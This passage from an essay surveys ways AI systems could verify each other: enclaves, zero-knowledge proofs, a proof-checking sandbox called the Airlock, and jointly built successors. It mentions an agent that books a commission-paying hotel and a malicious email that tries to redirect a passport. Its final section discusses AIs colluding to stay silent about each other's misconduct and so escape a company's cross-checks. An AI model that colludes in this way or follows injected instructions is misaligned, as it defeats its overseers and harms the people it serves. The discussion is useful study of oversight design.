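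Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for rival states. A third country or an international body would host it, both rivals would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each rival might also be able to wipe the machines. Cameras, microphones and power meters could reveal tampering without showing what the chips compute, although very detailed power readings can leak data. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems.

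The rivals would also have to trust the chips. The most advanced ones are too complex to inspect after manufacture, and their makers keep the designs secret. Simpler chips are easier to verify but slower. One compromise is to run the models on fast, untrusted chips enclosed in slower hardware that both sides have checked and that controls everything going in or out.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid most of this. B runs the model on its own machine and A checks the proof on a separate one, so A never has to trust B's hardware. Proofs are the better choice for rivals if the questions don't have to stay secret and the test is simple enough to write as equations. A needs shared hardware if it wants to keep its questions secret or run white-box tools.

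When the two sides share hardware, it matters who wrote the test. Harack and colleagues give the example of a state that could learn what a rival's forces can miss by testing whether the rival's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. B therefore has reason to inspect A's test, while A has reason to hide it.

One suggestion applies commit-then-challenge to the test. A commits to its test, B then reveals a program that looks for forbidden questions, and the enclave runs that program on the test. Each program works only once, because A can write its next test to get past it. Another suggestion is to randomly replace parts of A's test with open-source versions that both sides helped write. If the results change sharply, A probably misdescribed its test.

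A human assessor could examine the secret material and report a single bit, but nobody can erase what the assessor remembers. Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. A and B could instead use an AI assessor and then delete it, but they would first have to agree that it is honest, which is the problem they started with.

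Even an innocent test reveals something about its author. In the driver's test for values, A offered B 3 units of money for 1 unit of harm, and then 1 for 1, because A's own weight on harm lies between 1 and 3. If the offers were closer together, A would learn more about B, but B would also learn more about A and could use that when they bargain over the price. A can hide its weight by adding irrelevant questions, but this makes the test longer.

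### When one side is much more capable

Behavioural tests get weaker as the capability gap between the two AIs grows. If B is far more capable than A, it is more likely to recognise A's tests, find a bug in the scoring program or write answers that mislead A's judge. A may also lack the computing power to simulate B, while B can simulate A many times over.

Checks based on proofs are more reliable, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a system built on this difference. The parties write a formal contract, and the agent doing the work runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock. Before each tool use, the agent must supply a proof that the action will keep to the contract under every outcome the agreed model of the tool allows. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and blocks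 the action if the proof fails.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate and requires hotels to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists that the booking meets the contract, and the Airlock blocks it. When a malicious email persuades the agent to send the passport to a stranger, the Airlock blocks that too, without having to detect the trick. The Airlock holds a €300 payment from the start and releases it once the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa granted, so the family cannot withhold the money and the agency cannot collect it early. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets a refund.

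Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold for any agent, including a malicious one, under assumptions that do not involve the agent. A could therefore use such a contract with an agent far more capable than itself. They have so far developed the construction only for one agent under one contract, so a deal in which A and B both act would require extending it.

A capable agent can still exploit the parts that A has to get right in advance. A fixed AI model rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and its ratings are treated as the truth, so an agent that can influence the reviews can influence the ratings. A capable agent may also notice a gap in the contract that A missed. The recent attacks on enclaves also make the choice of host important, although Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock because both parties check its software by remote attestation.

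Cryptographic proofs have a different weakness. Their soundness depends on the prover being unable to solve certain mathematical problems, and a vastly more capable B is the agent most likely to solve them.

The stronger agent, B, also has a reason to make itself easier to check, since otherwise A will refuse the deal. B can put the action that matters under the control of a short program that A can read. This doesn't help if B can take what A has without a deal.

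### Building a successor together

Dai suggested in 2008 that two AIs might avoid these checks by merging. They would build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their utility functions, then hand everything over to it. Companies that merge save the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, but they take on the lasting cost of making managers and staff serve the owners' interests. Dai argued that merging AIs would not have this lasting problem, because each original AI would only have to check the new one once, while watching it being built.

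Suppose there are three possible projects. A values them at 10, 6 and 0, and B values them at 0, 6 and 10. With equal weights, the successor chooses the middle project, which scores 6 against 5 for the others. If A's weight is 0.7, the successor chooses A's favourite, which scores 7. A and B would therefore bargain over the weights. To set them, each has to tell the other what it wants, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

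Tim Freeman made a related proposal that keeps the agents separate. Agent A proves what code it runs by letting agent B watch the construction of a new version of A. A then gives the new version all its resources and shuts down. B can do the same. Dai's version needs only one new machine, but in both versions one agent has to transfer its resources before the other does.

In later forum discussions, Dai gave a rule that makes it safe for either AI to hand over its resources first. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted. It carries out the joint plan only if both hand over their resources.

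The rule works in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If both agents transfer, the successor cooperates for both, and each gets 3. If A transfers and B keeps control of its own move, the successor defects for A. B then gets at most 1, and A gets at least the 1 it would have got without a successor. Transferring is never worse than holding back and defecting, so it no longer matters who goes first. Fair exchange is harder because a party that has handed over its goods cannot get them back.

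Forum critics objected that the argument assumes the technology it needs. One asked for two simple programs that could carry out a joint construction in a formal setting. The reply described a service that takes a program from each player and reliably builds the machine, but the hard part is building that machine so that both sides trust it. The successor must also know whether B has handed over everything. If B secretly keeps a copy of itself and some computing power, it can benefit from the joint plan and still act alone. This is the same problem of other running code.

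A deeper objection is that today's AIs are trained networks, which have no specification. Watching construction is enough if the builders write the program to a specification. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification, but not a language model with 13 billion parameters, at least with current proof systems. (Proving that a model gave a certain answer, as FlashProve does for much larger models, is a different task.) A and B could therefore watch every step of training and still not know which goals the successor had learned.

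Building a successor together would still give the two AIs more assurance than they could get from checking an existing rival. They could choose the training data and generate the random numbers jointly, which would prevent a dishonest trainer from hiding an undetectable backdoor in its random choices. Since both would own the successor, neither would have a reason to withhold its weights, and both could run any white-box test, though these tests miss many hidden goals.

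The idea is more practical for hardware and short programs. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet technical teams worked together on tools for nuclear verification. They also note that checking every inch of an existing building might use up some of the savings from not building a new one. A and B could likewise work together on a small program that controls a shared account, without extending the joint work to their own minds.

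### The methods compared

The table describes each method as A would use it to check B. In a two-way check, B has to accept the same terms with the roles swapped.

| Method | What it establishes | What A must trust | What leaks | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | B's behaviour on those questions | That B did not recognise the test | B's answers and A's questions | Leading commercial models |
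| Inspection of weights and activations | Whether familiar signs of lies or hidden goals appear | That the tools work on this model | B's weights, unless an enclave hides them | Leading commercial models, inspected by their owners |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | That the committed model gave the answer | The cryptography and A's own checking program | The answer and the question | 400 billion parameters, with one token per proof |
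| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That certain code and data produced the weights | The cryptography and whoever chose the data | Whatever B discloses about the data | 10 million parameters for ordinary training steps, 13 billion for light fine-tuning steps |
| Secure enclave | That an agreed program reached this verdict on these weights | The chip maker, the code and whoever holds the machine | The verdict, and sometimes patterns of memory use | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one GPU |
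| Re-running or fingerprinting replies | That the checked model processed the reply or, with a shared seed, probably wrote it | Whoever runs the comparison | B's weights, to whoever runs the comparison | At least 9 billion parameters |
| Proof attached to each action | That the action obeys a written rule | The rule and the software that enforces it | The action, apart from any private data | Worked examples, such as the travel contract |
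| Programs that read each other | How each program responds to the other | That B runs the program it shows | B's program | Short programs |
| Deposits and reputation | That cheating does not pay, up to some limit | Whoever detects and judges cheating | B's record and the size of its deposit | Escrow in payment systems for AI agents |
| Jointly built successor | How the new agent was made | That its construction determines its goals, and that B holds nothing back | Each agent's values | None |

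Only the first two methods examine B's values directly, and their results depend on B failing to hide those values. The methods with stronger guarantees establish something narrower. For one valuable deal, a sensible approach would therefore rely mostly on rules for each action and on deposits, and use tests mainly to screen out partners that are easy to catch.

### Preventing conflict or enabling collusion

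Harack and colleagues give the main argument for two-way checks. States sometimes miss deals that would benefit both sides because neither can tell whether the other is complying. Towards the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements possible, eventually including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. AIs that negotiate for rival companies or states could face the same obstacle, and the people they represent could lose a great deal if a negotiation failed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists binding commitments, reputation systems and claims that reveal only selected facts among its measures for preventing harm in dealings between agents from different organisations.

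The opposing argument is that people sometimes benefit when AIs cannot trust each other. Suppose a company has A and B check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. A and B may then face a Prisoner's Dilemma, where staying silent is cooperating and reporting is defecting. Each does better by reporting, so both report, and the company learns what happened. If they can make enforceable promises to each other, both stay silent. In the story that gives the dilemma its name, the public likewise benefits because two suspects under questioning cannot bind themselves to stay silent.

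In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2023) expects AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" and thinks this is good. He doubts that even superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks they could. If Hotz is right, people might be able to play hostile AIs off against each other.

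Results about programs such as FairBot support Yudkowsky's position when the programs are short and readable, but proving anything about large networks is difficult, which supports Hotz's. An unreadable network can still make a binding promise by handing the decision to a short program or acting through something like the Airlock, so people should not rely on opacity to keep AIs from colluding. Copies of one model may need even less help, since each already has a lot of information about how the other will behave.

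People have more control over the infrastructure. Most of these checks need enclaves, logs or someone to hold deposits, and the people who provide these can refuse to enforce an agreement they are not allowed to read. Secrecy makes this harder, because a proof that hides B's rule from A can also hide it from B's owner. An owner who lets an agent make binding promises should therefore insist on seeing the full terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent commits to anything irreversible or of high value. It suggests cancellation periods for large deals, but notes that people can resolve disputes only at human speed.
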